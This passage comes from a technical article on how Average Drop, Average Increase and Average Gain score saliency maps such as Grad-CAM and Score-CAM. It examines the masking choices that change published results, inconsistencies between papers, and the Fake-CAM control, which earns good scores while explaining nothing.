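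The disagreement between AD and AI in the Grad-CAM++ paper is harder to dismiss. On Pascal VOC, with both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ scores better on AD and Grad-CAM scores better on AI. The gap in AI is 62 images with each network.

The two scores together contain more information than either does alone. An image on which confidence rises adds nothing to AD, so the whole of AD comes from the remaining images. Dividing AD by their share gives the average drop on those images:

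$$\text{average drop where confidence did not rise}=\frac{\mathrm{AD}}{1-\mathrm{AI}/100}$$

With VGG-16, the average drop on images where confidence did not rise is 19.53 / 0.8104, or 24.1 percent, for Grad-CAM++ and 28.54 / 0.7857, or 36.3 percent, for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM raised the network's confidence on slightly more images, but on the rest its average drop was about 1.5 times that of Grad-CAM++. ResNet-50 shows the same pattern, with drops of 20.1 percent for Grad-CAM++ and 26.7 percent for Grad-CAM.

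One possible explanation is that Grad-CAM marks smaller areas. Pascal VOC photographs often contain objects from several classes, so keeping only a small area may remove an object from another class and raise the probability of the correct class. In other images, doing so would remove part of the correct object. Chattopadhyay and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they say that Grad-CAM often covers only part of an object.

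The AD result should carry more weight than the AI result when choosing between the two methods on this dataset. The methods differ greatly in how much confidence was lost, but only slightly in how often it rose. The paper does not report how much confidence rose. AG measures this, but it did not exist in 2017.

The averages of 24.1 and 36.3 percent come from different sets of images, because the two methods raise confidence on different photographs. Anyone who has saved the values for each image can sort the images into four groups according to whether each map raises confidence. Comparing the drops within the group where neither map does so removes the problem. Looking at some of the images where only Grad-CAM raises confidence would show whether rival objects are the reason.

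AG can also disagree with AD. Zhang and colleagues also tested DeiT-B, a vision transformer. Grad-CAM had a much lower AD than Score-CAM (33.5 against 53.6), but Score-CAM had the higher AG (2.2 against 1.7). Their AI was almost equal, at 12.5 for Grad-CAM and 12.2 for Score-CAM. Both methods failed to raise confidence on nearly nine images in ten, so the 20-point gap in AD is far more informative about how they behaved than the half-point gap in AG.

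The formulas also set limits that can reveal errors in published tables. AD and AI cannot add up to more than 100, because each image adds to only one of them, by at most 100 percent. AG cannot exceed AI, because only images whose confidence rises count toward AG, each by at most 100 percent. For Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B, another vision transformer, Zhang and colleagues report an AG of 1.5 and an AI of 1.0, which breaks the second limit. At least one of these figures must be wrong, and the error affects the ranking. By AI, Grad-CAM++ is the worst of the methods they tested on that network, but by AG it ranks ahead of XGrad-CAM and Layer-CAM.

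## Making the masked image: choices that change the score

Four teams have published an Average Drop (AD) for Grad-CAM on VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report 46.56, Wang and colleagues 47.8, and Poppi and colleagues 66.42. Zhang and colleagues report 14.2 on a poster about *Opti-CAM*. The teams agree on what AD measures, so the differences must come from how they ran the test.

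Choices about the map affect only *o*, while the network's weights, the class, and the selection and preparation of the photographs affect both *p* and *o*.

### From feature maps to a mask

Computing a class activation map starts with choosing a layer. Chattopadhyay et al. and Poppi et al. used the last convolutional layer. Wang et al. also prefer it but allow any other. An earlier layer gives a finer grid, but its feature maps respond to edges and textures all over the picture, so the masked image can be a scatter of small bright patches.

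In VGG-16, "the last layer" can mean either the last convolutional layer, which produces grids of 14 by 14 cells, or the pooling layer after it, which reduces them to 7 by 7 by keeping the highest value in each block of four. A single active cell in a feature map covers 16 by 16 pixels (0.5 percent of the image) before pooling and 32 by 32 pixels (2 percent) after. A map from the pooled grid will therefore usually leave more of the image visible, which tends to raise *o* and lower AD. ResNet-50 has no such pooling layer and averages its last 7 by 7 grids directly.

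The grid then has to be enlarged to the size of the image. Bilinear interpolation turns the step between a bright cell and a dark one into a gradual fade. Copying each cell's value to all its pixels keeps the step, so the masked image contains straight edges that were not in the photograph. Bicubic interpolation, which fits smoother curves, can overshoot the range from 0 to 1, making some pixels brighter than the original unless the user clips the values. *JAFAR* uses the three scores to evaluate ways of enlarging feature maps, and keeps the rule for weighting the maps fixed. Most other papers compare weighting rules, and in those comparisons a method with its own way of enlarging the grid may score better or worse for that reason alone.

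The way the map is scaled can also change the score. For a map with cell values of 2, 4 and 10, min-max scaling gives 0, 0.25 and 1, while dividing by the maximum gives 0.2, 0.4 and 1. Dividing by the maximum hides no part of the image completely here, so *o* will usually be higher. The two rules agree if the lowest value is 0, which is common after the ReLU step. Chattopadhyay and colleagues mention min-max scaling only for a separate localisation test, not for AD.

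Whether the ReLU comes before the scaling matters more. If a raw Grad-CAM map runs from −3 to 5, applying the ReLU first turns every cell at or below 0 black. Without the ReLU, min-max scaling turns a value of 0 into 3/8, so a cell with no net evidence for the class keeps 37.5 percent of its brightness.

A map with no positive values becomes zero everywhere after the ReLU, and the min-max rule then divides zero by zero. Many programs avoid the error by adding a tiny constant to the denominator. The mask is then all black, and the image typically counts as a drop of nearly 100 percent. Other programs may return an invalid number or skip the image, so it is worth counting how many maps have no positive values.

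### Soft masks and cut-offs

Chattopadhyay and colleagues multiply the image by the unmodified map, which gives a soft mask. For their AD and AI test, Wang and colleagues instead limited the number of positive pixels in each map so that half of the image was muted. This stops a method from gaining an advantage by spreading low values over the whole image.

Their description leaves open whether the other half of the pixels kept their map values or were set to 1. For example, a soft mask with four pixels valued at 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a total of 1.9. Setting the lower two to 0 reduces the total to 1.5, but also setting the upper two to 1 brings it to 2. A cut-off can therefore show either less or more of the image than the soft mask.

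The difference is large for real maps. On VGG-16, Poppi and colleagues measured an average map value of 15.65 percent for Grad-CAM and 26.33 percent for Grad-CAM++. A mask that shows half the pixels at full brightness has an average of 50 percent, about three times their Grad-CAM figure. If the remaining pixels keep their soft values instead, the cut-off may change almost nothing, because a Grad-CAM map that is already zero over more than half the image has no positive pixels to remove.

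These averages also help to explain why Grad-CAM has a much worse AD than Grad-CAM++ in the tests by Poppi and colleagues (66.42 against 32.88), since its masked images are much darker. But brightness doesn't fully explain the scores, because Score-CAM maps average only 20.27 percent and have the lowest AD of the real methods, at 26.13.

### Fading to black or to the mean colour

Software usually normalises the colours of a photograph before it enters a network. Wang and colleagues scaled the pixel values to between 0 and 1, subtracted a mean from each channel (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue), and divided by a standard deviation (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225). The saliency map can multiply the image before or after this step, and the results look quite different.

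Multiplying first darkens a pixel towards black. Multiplying afterwards moves it towards the mean colour, a brownish grey. Write *x* for a pixel's value, *M* for the map's value there, μ for the mean and σ for the standard deviation. Then

$$M\cdot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}=\frac{\big(Mx+(1-M)\mu\big)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The right-hand side equals the photograph blended with the mean colour and then normalised. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, the mean for red is about 124. A pixel with a red value of 200 and a map value of 0.5 ends up at 100 if the multiplication comes before normalisation and at 162 if it comes after. A dark pixel with a red value of 20 and a map value of 0 goes to 0 in the first case and to 124 in the second, so masking after normalisation brightens it.

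The order also determines which pixels the test cannot assess because masking leaves them unchanged. These are black pixels if the map multiplies the raw image, and pixels of the mean colour if it multiplies the normalised image.

Black is an unusual input for the network. After normalisation it becomes about −2.1 in the red channel, −2.0 in the green and −1.8 in the blue. The mean colour becomes 0, which most convolutional networks also use to pad the borders of an image, so the network has processed zeros around the edge of every training image. This is a reason to expect a higher *o* with the mean colour, but none of the four teams reports a comparison.

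Users can easily make this choice without noticing. TorchCAM multiplies the map by whatever input the user passes to the metric. If that input is already normalised, as most pretrained models require, the masked parts fade to the mean colour. To get black, the user has to pass in raw images and have the model normalise them as its first step.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues multiply the map by "the original image", which suggests that fully masked pixels become black. Wang and colleagues describe their normalisation in detail and set Score-CAM's baseline image to 0, but they do not say whether 0 means black or the mean colour, or when they apply the mask in the AD test.

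### The class and the photographs

Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the predicted class, and the main alternative is the true label. A supplement to *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* defines both versions of the test, calling the true label "target" and the network's choice "predicted", and the paper reports results for each. Wang and colleagues and Poppi and colleagues also write "target class", but they may mean the class the map is supposed to explain.

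The two versions are identical for images that the network classifies correctly. They differ only on images it misclassifies, where the true label has a probability of at most 0.5 because another class ranks above it. VGG-16 misclassifies a little under 30 percent of the ImageNet validation images. The drop for each of those images can change by at most 100 percentage points, so switching versions can change AD by at most 30 points.

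The sample can also matter. Poppi and colleagues used all 50,000 validation images so that others could repeat the test exactly, while Wang and colleagues drew 2,000 at random. Because each drop lies between 0 and 100 percent, the standard deviation cannot exceed 50 points, so an AD from 2,000 random images has a standard error of at most about 1.1 points. That is precise enough to show large differences between methods but may not be enough for small ones, such as the 2.3 points between Grad-CAM (47.8) and Grad-CAM++ (45.5) in Wang and colleagues' results. The AI values for these two methods, 19.6 and 18.9, reflect a difference of only 14 images.

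How the photographs are prepared can also change what the network sees, and so change both *p* and *o*. Poppi and colleagues resized each photograph and cut out a central square of 224 by 224 pixels. Wang and colleagues report only normalisation and resizing to 224 by 224, which would squash a wide photograph but keep its edges.

### Tracing the four values

The table shows the published scores for VGG-16 on ImageNet, together with what each team reports about its procedure.

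| | Chattopadhyay and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Poppi and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues (poster) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, AD | 46.56 | 47.8 | 66.42 | 14.2 |
| Grad-CAM++, AD | 36.84 | 45.5 | 32.88 | 17.1 |
| Grad-CAM, AI | 13.42 | 19.6 | 5.92 | 40.6 |
| Grad-CAM++, AI | 17.05 | 18.9 | 20.10 | 33.4 |
| Network weights | Caffe | PyTorch | not stated | not stated |
| Layer | last convolutional | not stated for this test | last convolutional | not stated |
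| Mask | soft | half of the pixels muted | soft | soft |
| Class | predicted | "target class" | "target class" | "class of interest" |
| Images | validation set | 2,000 at random | all 50,000 | validation set, number not stated |

The close match between the Grad-CAM values, 46.56 and 47.8, is probably a coincidence. The two teams used different masks and different copies of VGG-16, one from the Caffe library and one from PyTorch, and their results for Grad-CAM++ are almost nine points apart.

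The ranking of the two methods also changes. Grad-CAM++ has the lower AD in the first three columns, by a wide margin in the third, but on the poster Grad-CAM has the lower AD and the higher AI and AG. The poster and the results of Poppi and colleagues therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which method scores better.

The widest gap, between 14.2 and 66.42, is 52 points. Random sampling of the images cannot explain a gap that large unless the poster's sample was tiny, and the choice of class can explain at most 30 points of it. Differences in the maps or the masking must explain much of the rest, unless the copies of VGG-16 behave very differently.

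For ResNet-50, Poppi and colleagues get almost the same AD as Zhang and colleagues for Grad-CAM++ (12.82 and 12.9) and Score-CAM (8.61 and 8.6), but a much higher AD for Grad-CAM (32.99 and 12.2). A different fill colour or set of images would probably have affected all three methods, so differences in the Grad-CAM maps themselves most likely explain the gap.

The ReLU step could produce this pattern. Grad-CAM gives some feature maps negative weights, while Grad-CAM++ and the published Score-CAM algorithm give them only positive ones. If the feature maps contain no negative values, the weighted sums for those two methods cannot be negative, so leaving out the ReLU would affect only the Grad-CAM maps, making them brighter. However, the poster's definition of Grad-CAM includes the ReLU, so the code would have to differ from the definition. The two procedures must also differ in some other way,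 because the nearly all-ones Fake-CAM has an AD of 0.38 in one and 0.8 in the other.

On VGG-16, all three methods have a much lower AD on the poster (13.5 against 26.13 for Score-CAM), so something else must differ on this network. The difference could come from taking the map after the pooling layer instead of before it, which would not affect ResNet-50 because it lacks that layer. But the poster does not name the layer, and using a different copy of VGG-16 might have a similar effect.

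The poster reports two different AD values for the same method on the same network. Grad-CAM scores 14.2 in the main table and 15.0 in a second table, while Score-CAM scores 13.5 in the main table and 12.5 in the second. The tables may use different images, though the poster does not state this. Differences of a point or less between methods deserve little weight when the same team's scores for a single method can differ by that much.

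An AD taken from an earlier paper is therefore a poor baseline for a new method. A fair comparison runs both methods through the same code, on the same images and network. Publishing that code also gives readers most of the details missing from the table.

### Scores that remove the salient part

Some papers use the same names for the reverse test, which hides the parts that the map marks as important and leaves the rest visible. If the map is good, hiding those parts should cause a large fall in confidence, so a higher Average Drop and a lower Average Increase are better.

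*Canonical Saliency Maps* (John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar, 2021) applies the reversed test to networks that analyse faces, multiplying the image by 1 − *M* instead of *M*. It keeps the names "Average Drop %", "% Increase in confidence" and "Win %" from Grad-CAM++, but a good result now has a high Average Drop % and a low % Increase in confidence. A high Win % is still good.

One of their reasons is that face networks learn from whole faces. Such a network may be less confident when given only a few relevant features than when given a vague central region, even if the features matter more. Hiding a few features leaves enough of the face for the network to interpret. They also found that some maps miss the face and mark scattered parts of the picture, and that ordinary masking can then leave an image close to the original, which scores well.

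The reversed test is also easy to game. A map that is almost 1 everywhere turns almost the whole image black, so confidence collapses and the reversed score is nearly perfect. The same map has a nearly perfect ordinary AD. John and colleagues prevent this by rescaling all the maps for an image to the same total, so that a method cannot improve its score just by marking a larger area. The total must be low enough that no value exceeds 1, since 1 − *M* would otherwise be negative.

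In *G-CAME*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) use a reversed Average Drop for object detectors, which name each object and draw a box around it. They keep the highest 20 percent of the map's values, set the rest to 0, and blend the marked pixels with the average colour of the image. They then multiply the class probability by the overlap between the old box and the best-matching new one. If the box moves so that the overlap is 0.8 but the probability stays at 0.9, the result is 0.72, which counts as a 20 percent drop in confidence even though the class probability hasn't changed.

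In this test a higher drop is better, so a reader who applied the usual rule that lower is better would misread the results. G-CAME, the method Nguyen and colleagues introduce, has a drop of 36.8 percent, and an older method called D-RISE has 42.3 percent. D-RISE therefore does better, as they acknowledge.

Average Drop in Deletion is another reversed score, as the word "Deletion" suggests. The other names don't make this clear, so the safest guide is the formula for the masked image. If it contains 1 − *M*, the test removes what the map marks.

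### Images the network has never seen

Whichever part of the image a test hides, the network has to classify a picture unlike any in its training data. Ordinary photographs rarely have large areas of pure black around an object. The network's early filters can respond to the mask's border much as they would to the edge of an object. The black areas also change the feature maps that later layers sum.

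These side effects directly affect the scores. Suppose that masking lowers confidence from 0.8 to 0.5, a drop of 37.5 percent. If an equally dark mask that hid nothing relevant would have lowered it to 0.6, then 25 of those points come from the picture's odd appearance, but all 37.5 count against the map in AD. Darkness can also make the map look better than it is. If it suppresses a rival class more than the class of interest, *o* rises, and the rise counts in AI and AG as if the map had removed distracting context.

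Methods produce maps with different areas, brightness and edges, so the error will affect some methods more than others. This matters because it can change their ranking, whereas an equal error for every method would not.

#### The object box and its background

The box study by Zhang and colleagues shows that these effects can be hard to distinguish from real reliance on context. VGG-16's confidence fell less when it was given only the area outside the annotated box than when it was given only the box (an AD of 44.0 against 67.2), and the background also scored better on AG and AI.

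They also cut the maps of nine methods along the edge of the box and scored each part separately. In this test, the whole Grad-CAM map has an AD of 15.0, the part inside the box has 72.6, and the part outside has 52.1. The outside part also has the higher AG (6.0 against 1.8) and AI (19.4 against 8.4). The same order holds for every method, including the nearly all-ones map.

One reading is that VGG-16 relies heavily on context, and there is good evidence that it does to some extent. With the box blacked out, the network keeps an average of 56 percent of its original confidence, if rises count as no change. Random guessing among a thousand classes would give each a probability of 0.001. A black rectangle is not in itself evidence of a tricycle, so much of the remaining confidence probably comes from what is still visible.

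The two masks differ in shape, so this result doesn't show that the background matters more than the object. One mask leaves a bright rectangle with a black frame, and the other leaves a picture with a black hole. The frame may disturb the network more. The hole also reveals the object's size and proportions, which could help with some classes.

The two regions may also differ in size, but the poster does not report the area of the boxes, and its other results suggest conflicting values. With the nearly all-ones map, 28.5 percent of the map's total value lies inside the annotated box, so the box should cover about that share of the image on average. But the same map has a localisation error of 54.0 percent. Its predicted box surrounds the whole picture, and a predicted box usually counts as correct if its overlap with the annotated box is at least half. The annotated box would then have to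 fill at least half the picture in 46 percent of cases, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 28.5 percent.

The choice of class is another possible confounder. The poster refers only to a "class of interest", which could mean the labelled class or the predicted one. If the scores use the predicted class, then on images that VGG-16 misclassifies, the box may surround a different object from the one predicted. For example, if a photograph is labelled "dog" but the network predicts "sofa", hiding the dog could easily raise the network's confidence in "sofa".

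The cut maps do not show which of the two readings is right either. Using either part of a Grad-CAM map as the mask lowers the network's confidence far more than using the whole map, but each part leaves out some evidence and adds a sharp, straight edge. A better test would compare masks of the same size and shape in different positions, use only images that the network classifies correctly, and repeat the comparison with more than one fill colour. The study supports the claim that VGG-16 uses context, but not that context matters more to it than the object.

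#### Four ways of hiding a patch in breast MRI

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* tested the effect of the fill directly, though with deletion and insertion instead of AD. The classifier was a transformer that labels breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It correctly labeled 57 percent of the 116 test scans. For deletion, where a lower score is better, the researchers hid patches of each scan 5 percent at a time.

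They hid patches by painting them black, painting them white, giving them the lowest intensity found in the scan, or using attention masking, which stops the transformer from using a patch at all, so no colour has to be chosen. The table gives the deletion scores for three of the saliency methods and for a random order.

| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
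| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |

With black patches, the saliency methods score almost the same as a random order, and HiResCAM scores slightly worse. With attention masking, every method clearly beats random. Someone who used only black patches might conclude that none of the maps were faithful.

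The paper attributes the poor separation to artefacts from unnatural inputs and treats it as a general problem with fixed intensities. Its table supports this only for black patches. With white patches, the two leading methods are well ahead of random, and with the lowest intensity, all the methods are.

The paper also concludes that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how the test hides the patches, which is a stronger claim than the table supports. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout take the first two places in every column. They swap places between black and white masking, but their confidence intervals overlap each time, so the change could be due to chance. Under attention masking, the table gives two variants of another method, GMAR, a score of 0.412 each, but a second table gives them 0.445 and 0.447. At least one table must contain an error, which makes the lower places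 hard to interpret.

The results also depend on how much of the curve is scored and whether the map is specific to one class. Over the first 30 percent of patches, Gradient Attention Rollout does better than Grad-CAM (0.110 against 0.117), but the two tie over the full curve. Averaging the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes, instead of using one class's map, worsens the deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475. Maps that are not specific to the class being scored are therefore at a disadvantage, and comparing them with class-specific maps partly measures that difference.

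These numbers do not carry over directly to AD on photographs. The researchers set their black patches to 10 standard deviations below the mean, outside the range of any test scan, whereas black in a normalised ImageNet photograph is only about 2 below, so the disturbance may well be milder there. Attention masking works only on transformers, and it normally removes a patch completely or not at all, so a soft map would first need a cut-off. For soft maps on a convolutional network, a practical check is to compute the scores once with black and once with the mean colour, and see whether the ranking of methods changes.

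## Testing the scores with a map that explains nothing

One way to test a faithfulness score is to apply it to a map that contains no information about the network. If such a map gets a good score, a good score alone is not evidence that a map is faithful. Poppi and colleagues tested AD and AI this way with Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except in one corner, where it is 0. Fake-CAM is the same for every photograph, class and network, so it cannot explain any prediction.

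### How to build Fake-CAM

Poppi and colleagues describe Fake-CAM as a class activation map that gives each feature map a grid of weights, instead of the single weight most methods use. The top-left weight in each grid is 0 and the rest are 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of feature maps in the layer. According to the paper, the resulting map is 1 almost everywhere.

The printed weights would not produce that map. Multiplying every feature map by 1/*N* and adding the products gives the average feature map:

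$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{N}A^k_{ij}=\bar{A}_{ij}$$

Suppose a layer has two feature maps, with values of 4 and 0 in one cell and 1 and 5 in another. The formula averages these to 2 and 3, not 1 and 1. The average also changes from one photograph to the next, so it contains some information about where the layer responds. The formula gives a map of ones only if every feature map is full of ones.

The published results show that the researchers did use a map of ones. Fake-CAM's complexity, their term for the average value of a map, is 100.00 percent on all six networks. An average feature map would have a much lower value after scaling. The zero must also be tiny, because one zero cell would reduce the average to about 98 percent in a 7 by 7 grid and to 99.5 percent in a 14 by 14 grid. A single zero pixel out of 50,176 leaves the average at 99.998 percent, which rounds to 100.00. An array of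 ones at the size of the image, with the top-left pixel set to 0, is therefore enough to reproduce the test.

AI depends entirely on that one pixel, since a plain map of ones would get an AI of 0. The zero also keeps min-max scaling from dividing zero by zero, as it would on a constant map, and the scaling leaves Fake-CAM unchanged. Poppi and colleagues put the zero in a corner because the object is unlikely to be there.

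### Results on six networks

They scored Fake-CAM on all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, using six convolutional networks. The table compares it with Score-CAM, which has the lowest AD and the highest AI of the real methods on every network.

| Network | Fake-CAM, AD | Score-CAM, AD | Fake-CAM, AI | Score-CAM, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.15 | 26.13 | 45.51 | 24.75 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.24 | 12.81 | 45.37 | 40.41 |
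| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 8.61 | 47.54 | 46.00 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.36 | 7.20 | 43.98 | 47.93 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 0.34 | 7.20 | 46.70 | 45.70 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 0.26 | 5.37 | 42.43 | 47.70 |

Fake-CAM has a better AD than the real methods on all six networks. Even the closest real result, Score-CAM on ResNeXt-101, is about 20 times as high as Fake-CAM's. Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM also does better on AI for all six networks, but Score-CAM has the higher AI on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101, by about 2,000 and 2,600 images, which is far too large a difference to be chance. Grad-CAM++ is also ahead of Fake-CAM on ResNeXt-101, but only by 42.63 to 42.43, or 100 images, which could be chance.

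Ties may partly explain these exceptions. A very confident network often returns a probability so close to 1 that changing one pixel does not alter the stored number, and Average Increase does not count a tie as a rise. Without ties, Fake-CAM might score closer to 50 and again beat Score-CAM. The paper does not report the number of ties.

Even with these exceptions, Fake-CAM has a higher AI than 22 of the paper's 25 results for real methods across the six networks. AI is meant to reward the removal of distracting context, so a map that removes one pixel should not score higher than real methods in nearly every case.

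Domeniconi and colleagues repeated the AD test on 1,000 ImageNet images with four networks, including Swin-Tiny, a transformer, and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network. Their controls included a map with every pixel set to 1 except one set to 0, and they concluded that AD does not reliably penalise trivial maps. *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (2023) credits Poppi and colleagues with showing that insertion and deletion are just as easy to manipulate. However, Fake-CAM has a worse deletion score than every real method on all six networks.

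Fake-CAM can also do well on scores that do not measure confidence. Zhang and colleagues report seven localisation scores, most of which compare a map with the annotated box around the object. Fake-CAM has the best result on five of them, on both ResNet-50 and VGG-16. One of the five is the pointing game, which checks whether the highest value in the map lies inside the box. Fake-CAM scores 99.8 percent, while no real method exceeds 70 percent. All but one of the pixels in its map share the highest value, so the result depends on how the code breaks ties. Fake-CAM comes last on the energy version of the game, which measures how much of the map's total value lies inside the box.

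### Average Gain as a repair

Zhang and colleagues introduced AG in response to Fake-CAM. The table gives their AG values for two convolutional networks and two transformers but omits their own method, Opti-CAM.

| Map | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.6 | 14.7 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 16.0 | 10.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Score-CAM | 26.6 | 15.6 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
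| XGrad-CAM | 17.6 | 14.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Layer-CAM | 15.0 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Extremal perturbation | 9.5 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

AG works as intended on the convolutional networks, where every real method has at least five times the AG of Fake-CAM. AI does much worse on the same data. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM has a higher AI than every other method in the table.

On the transformers, the gap shrinks and for some methods disappears. On ViT-B, XGrad-CAM has the same AG as Fake-CAM, and Layer-CAM's is lower. On DeiT-B, XGrad-CAM again ties with Fake-CAM, and Layer-CAM is only 0.1 ahead. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM still score clearly higher than Fake-CAM on both networks, but only by a few points.

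The tied maps get a low AG for opposite reasons. Fake-CAM has an AD of 0.3 on ViT-B because it hardly changes the photograph, while XGrad-CAM has an AD of 88.1 because its maps remove most of the network's confidence. AG counts every fall in confidence as zero, however large, so it can't distinguish these two cases.

XGrad-CAM may be a poor method for ViT-B, in which case a score near the control's would be fair. It was designed for convolutional networks, and its AD and AI on this transformer are also poor. But we cannot tell from AG alone whether the maps are uninformative, too dark, or unable to raise confidence.

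#### What AG detects

AG gives Fake-CAM a low score because the map changes almost nothing, not because the map is uninformative. Two examples show the difference.

First, if we squeeze the values of a perfectly faithful map into the range from 0.99 to 1 and set one corner pixel to 0, the other pixels keep their order, and we could still recover almost everything the original map showed. Min-max scaling would not undo the squeeze, because the map already runs from 0 to 1. But outside the corner, a pixel with a brightness of 200 never falls below 198, so the masked image looks like the original. AG would be close to 0, just as it is for Fake-CAM.

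Second, a map can raise AG without using any information from the network. In the box study by Zhang and colleagues, a mask that hides the annotated object and shows everything else has an AG of 2.8 on VGG-16. The mask comes from an annotation of the photograph and would be the same for any classifier. Layer-CAM, which uses the network's gradients and feature maps, has an AG of 2.7 in the same table, and Fake-CAM has 0.7.

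A map may score well without depending on the photograph at all. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, tested a fixed box in the centre of the picture. GoogLeNet had a slightly lower average loss on the central part than on the whole photograph, so its confidence in the correct class must have risen on at least some images. They enlarged the crop to fill the network's input instead of blacking out the rest, so this does not give an AG for a central mask. But it suggests that a map with the same bright circle in the middle for every picture could have a higher AG than Fake-CAM, because photographers tend to put the subject there.

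### Would anyone submit such a map?

One objection is that nobody would publish Fake-CAM as an explanation, because any reader would notice that the heatmap is a single colour. Researchers use AD and AI to compare real methods, and a score can fail on an absurd map but still rank sensible ones correctly.

The objection is partly right. Fake-CAM proves that a map can have a low AD without being faithful, but it does not prove that any published ranking of real methods is wrong.

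The argument that nobody would submit Fake-CAM is a weaker defence of Average Increase (AI). Fake-CAM raises confidence on more than 40 percent of images, so an AI of 40 is poor evidence that a method removes distractions.

An evaluation can also accidentally turn a real map into something close to Fake-CAM. *JAFAR* masks images by keeping pixels with a positive map value at full brightness and turning the rest black. If a map is positive everywhere and min-max scaling then sets its lowest value to 0, this rule would turn every other value into 1, producing Fake-CAM with the zero in a different place. The rule could also distort the paper's comparison of ways to enlarge feature maps, because spreading faint positive values over more of the image would leave more of it visible. However, *JAFAR* also reports ADCC, which includes a penalty for broad maps.

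Changing a heatmap's contrast can have a similar but milder effect. To illustrate a property of another metric, Domeniconi and colleagues raise the values of a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8. This keeps the pixels in the same order but turns 0.5 into 0.92 and 0.1 into 0.75. The masked image becomes much brighter, so AD would usually improve, although the map reveals nothing new about the network.

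Some papers, such as *SVD-Fusion CAM*, have stopped using AD and AI because of this flaw, but others still use them. *CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models* (2024) calls them "the two conventionally used metrics" and chooses them because they align with human interpretation and favour maps with contiguous regions. Agreement with human interpretation shows that a map is plausible, not that it is faithful. Favouring contiguous regions doesn't guard against Fake-CAM either, because its map is one contiguous region that covers nearly the whole image.

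### Do broad maps from real methods gain the same advantage?

The objection would fail if AD ranked real methods mainly by how much of the photograph they leave visible. The results of Poppi and colleagues allow a rough check. Each cell below gives a method's AD first and its average map value second, both in percent. A higher average value means a brighter masked image, either because the map covers a larger area or because it has higher values within the same area.

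| Network | Grad-CAM | Smooth Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 66.42 / 15.65 | 36.72 / 28.09 | 32.88 / 26.33 | 26.13 / 20.27 |
| ResNet-18 | 42.90 / 23.04 | 20.67 / 43.11 | 17.85 / 44.63 | 12.81 / 41.78 |
| ResNet-50 | 32.99 / 22.24 | 15.21 / 42.25 | 12.82 / 43.99 | 8.61 / 42.05 |
| ResNet-101 | 29.38 / 22.51 | 13.37 / 42.61 | 11.38 / 43.94 | 7.20 / 42.04 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 28.06 / 25.57 | 12.70 / 47.48 | 11.12 / 48.66 | 7.20 / 46.86 |
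| ResNeXt-101 | 24.12 / 25.45 | 9.49 / 49.24 | 9.74 / 46.27 | 5.37 / 46.83 |

Grad-CAM seems to fit the suspicion, since it has the lowest average value in every row and the worst AD. XGrad-CAM, which the paper reports only for VGG-16, has an even lower average value (13.68) and an even worse AD (73.84).

Including XGrad-CAM, the paper's results allow 40 comparisons between two real methods on the same network. The method with the higher average value has the lower AD in 28 of them. These 28 include all 22 comparisons that involve Grad-CAM or XGrad-CAM, but only 6 of the 18 among Smooth Grad-CAM++, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM. Among those three methods, the one that leaves more of the photograph visible usually has the worse AD.

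Score-CAM is the clearest exception. It has the lowest AD on every network, although its average value is lower than Smooth Grad-CAM++'s on all of them and lower than Grad-CAM++'s on five. AD can also change a lot while the average value stays almost constant. Score-CAM's average is about 42 percent on all three ResNets, but its AD falls from 12.81 on ResNet-18 to 7.20 on ResNet-101.

Individual photographs show both the effect of brightness and its limits. Poppi and colleagues print the figures for a tricycle on VGG-16:

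| Map of the tricycle | Drop | Average map value |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 93.26 | 8.91 |
| XGrad-CAM | 66.21 | 8.98 |
| Score-CAM | 38.51 | 9.91 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 59.92 | 20.24 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 25.86 | 37.66 |

The brightest map has the smallest drop, but the drops for the three darkest maps range from 38.51 to 93.26 percent even though their average values are almost the same. For these maps, which parts of the photograph remain visible must matter a great deal. Score-CAM also has a smaller drop than Grad-CAM++, although its average value is only about half as large.

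Two maps can have the same AD even when one leaves more than three times as much brightness as the other. For a photograph labelled "carbonara", all four methods have a drop of 0 on ResNet-50, although their average map values range from 18.57 percent for Grad-CAM to 58.80 percent for Smooth Grad-CAM++. Fake-CAM would also have a drop of 0, or very close to it.

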